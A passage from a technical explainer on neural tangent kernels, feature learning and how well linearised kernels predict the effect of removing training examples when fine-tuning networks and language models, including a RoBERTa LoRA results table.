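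Changes in the kernel can also reduce accuracy. When the labels came from the 400th eigenvector, a ResNet-18 fitted the training data quickly but did badly on test images. A linearised copy using the final kernel did the same, while one using the initial kernel learned slowly but did better on test images. The final kernel is more useful for attribution here, because the goal is to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes. However, linearising the ResNet-18 effectively switched off its batch normalisation, which may explain part of the difference between it and its copies.

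### Feature learning

A network's features are the values its last hidden layer computes for an input, and its output is a weighted sum of them. In feature learning, training changes these values substantially. In the infinite-width limit described by the neural tangent kernel, the change in each feature approaches zero.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that this results from the scaling, not from infinite width itself. In the earlier example, the summed output of 10,000 hidden units is divided by 100, and training changes the output by about 1 by moving each weight by about 0.01. If the sum is instead divided by 10,000 and the learning rate is multiplied by 10,000, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.0001, but each weight moves by about 1. Each unit then changes the output by about 0.0001, and together they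 still change it by about 1. But each unit has now changed by about as much as its original size, so the features and the kernel change too, however wide the network is.

Yang and Hu proved a general version for fully connected networks with tanh or smoothed ReLU units. They considered every way of scaling the initial weights, the layers' outputs and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some of these scalings make training blow up, and others leave the network's output unchanged during training. The rest lead to an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem applies when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows.

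The default scaling in PyTorch, a widely used software library, leads to a fixed kernel, because the learning rate must fall in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, in which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) gives related results that also cover transformers and the Adam optimiser.

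Their experiments included Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. With a fixed kernel, the vectors for cities and states remained essentially random. The infinitely wide network with feature learning solved word analogies better than finite networks did. As the finite networks grew wider, they approached its performance rather than that of the fixed kernel.

In the fixed-kernel limit, pre-training would be no better than random initialisation for learning a new task with a new final layer. The success of pre-trained models is therefore evidence that real networks learn features. But once a network has useful features, fine-tuning may need only small changes.

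### Fine-tuning language models

Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to fine-tuned language models in 2022. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malladi's group proved that fine-tuning with prompts can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, and that the prompts must be meaningful. They also proved a bound on the difference between the kernels for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In some of their experiments, fine-tuning did not behave linearly.

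Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make fine-tuning more linear by penalising the distance from the pre-trained parameters. For gradient descent on squared error, they prove a bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised copy. The bound keeps growing with training time, so it guarantees little about long runs.

They tested the approach with LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimiser. One task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and the other whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The table shows how far the parameters moved, the KL divergence between the predictions of the model and its linearised copy, and the model's accuracy.

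| Task | Penalty | Distance moved | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought the model closer to its linearised copy on both tasks with little loss of accuracy. Without a penalty, the gap on SST-2 was large, at 0.54. If the figures are averages per example, that is slightly more than the divergence between a coin toss and a 95%-confident prediction. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on this task was therefore not close to linear, although the paper's title suggests that it is.

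The distance moved also did not reliably indicate linearity. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 reduced the distance by almost 80% but did not change the divergence. The figures are for a single point during fine-tuning, so they can't show how many steps it takes for the linear approximation to become inaccurate.

The kernel ranked tasks by difficulty better than it matched the network's predictions, both in the experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues and in those by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues. The second group calculated the kernel from only 32 training examples before fine-tuning and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. When they fine-tuned the same set of parameters on four tasks, a lower ratio usually went with higher accuracy. The ratio was much less informative for choosing which parameters to train on a given task.

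Some researchers avoid the problem by training the linearised model itself, whose kernel is constant by construction. With squared error and gradient descent, the formulas for leaving out an example are exact for such a model. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists applications of this approach in continual learning, in adapting language models and in task arithmetic, which combines skills by adding and subtracting the parameter changes from separate fine-tuning runs.

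### From matching outputs to predicting removals

In all of these comparisons, the network and its linearised copy were trained on the same data. Even if their outputs match, the copy may not predict what happens when an example is removed. In the earlier case with two examples, A and B, whose gradients have an inner product of 0.6, the outputs on A and B both reach their target of 1, and removing B from training lowers the final output on B by 0.4. If the inner product were 0.1, both outputs would still reach 1, but removing B would lower the output on B by 0.9.

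The kernel at the start of training can also predict the effect of removing an example correctly even if the kernel later changes a lot. Suppose a model has the output a(w·x), where the number a starts at 1 and the two weights in w start at 0. It trains in very small steps on the inputs A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), both with a target of 1. During training, the kernel entry for A with itself rises from 1 to 2.30, and the entry for A with B rises from 0.6 to 1.61. If the model trains on A alone, w moves only in the direction of A, so the output on B ends at 0.6. Removing B therefore changes the output on B by −0.4, which is also what the starting kernel predicts.

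Predicting this effect requires the ratio of the two kernel entries, because a fixed-kernel model trained only on A outputs this ratio on B. The initial ratio of 0.6 gives the correct effect of −0.4, while the final ratio of 0.70 gives −0.3. The final kernel does worse here because training on B has already changed it. The initial kernel works because the model's output is always a linear function of its input. It may not work for networks with non-linear units, so retraining is the only way to find out which kernel is better for them.

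The initial kernel predicted the results of retraining best in Zhang and Zhang's experiments, which used a very wide network to suit the theory. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, TRAK predicted these results much better with gradients from later in training.

This agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that later kernels perform better. In their experiments, a kernel from less than halfway through training matched the full network's accuracy. TRAK's LDS, however, reached only 0.31 with gradients from epoch 25, which leaves most of the variation between retrained models unexplained. Compressed gradients and differences between random seeds account for some of this, so the low score can't be attributed entirely to non-linearity.

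For language models, the evidence from retraining is indirect. In *MathaMAGICal*, gradients from only the first checkpoint predicted the results of retraining much less accurately than MAGIC did, even over short stretches of training. But that comparison used simple inner products, which leave out how later training on other blocks changes each block's effect, so it did not fully test the kernel formula.

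Assuming the wrong optimiser can also cause errors, even when the network is almost linear. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 at their lowest learning rate, the parameters must have moved very little, yet the formula that assumed SGD still did much worse than the one for AdamW. The standard kernel has the same weakness, because it adds up products of gradients without AdamW's scaling.

A direct test would compare the leave-one-out formula, calculated from the kernel of a pre-trained language model, with the results of fine-tuning the model again without each example in turn. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared only predictions, so the small gap on CoLA under a strong penalty doesn't show that the kernel would pass this test. Attribution methods have moved from the initial kernel to gradients from the end of training (TRAK) or from every step (MAGIC).
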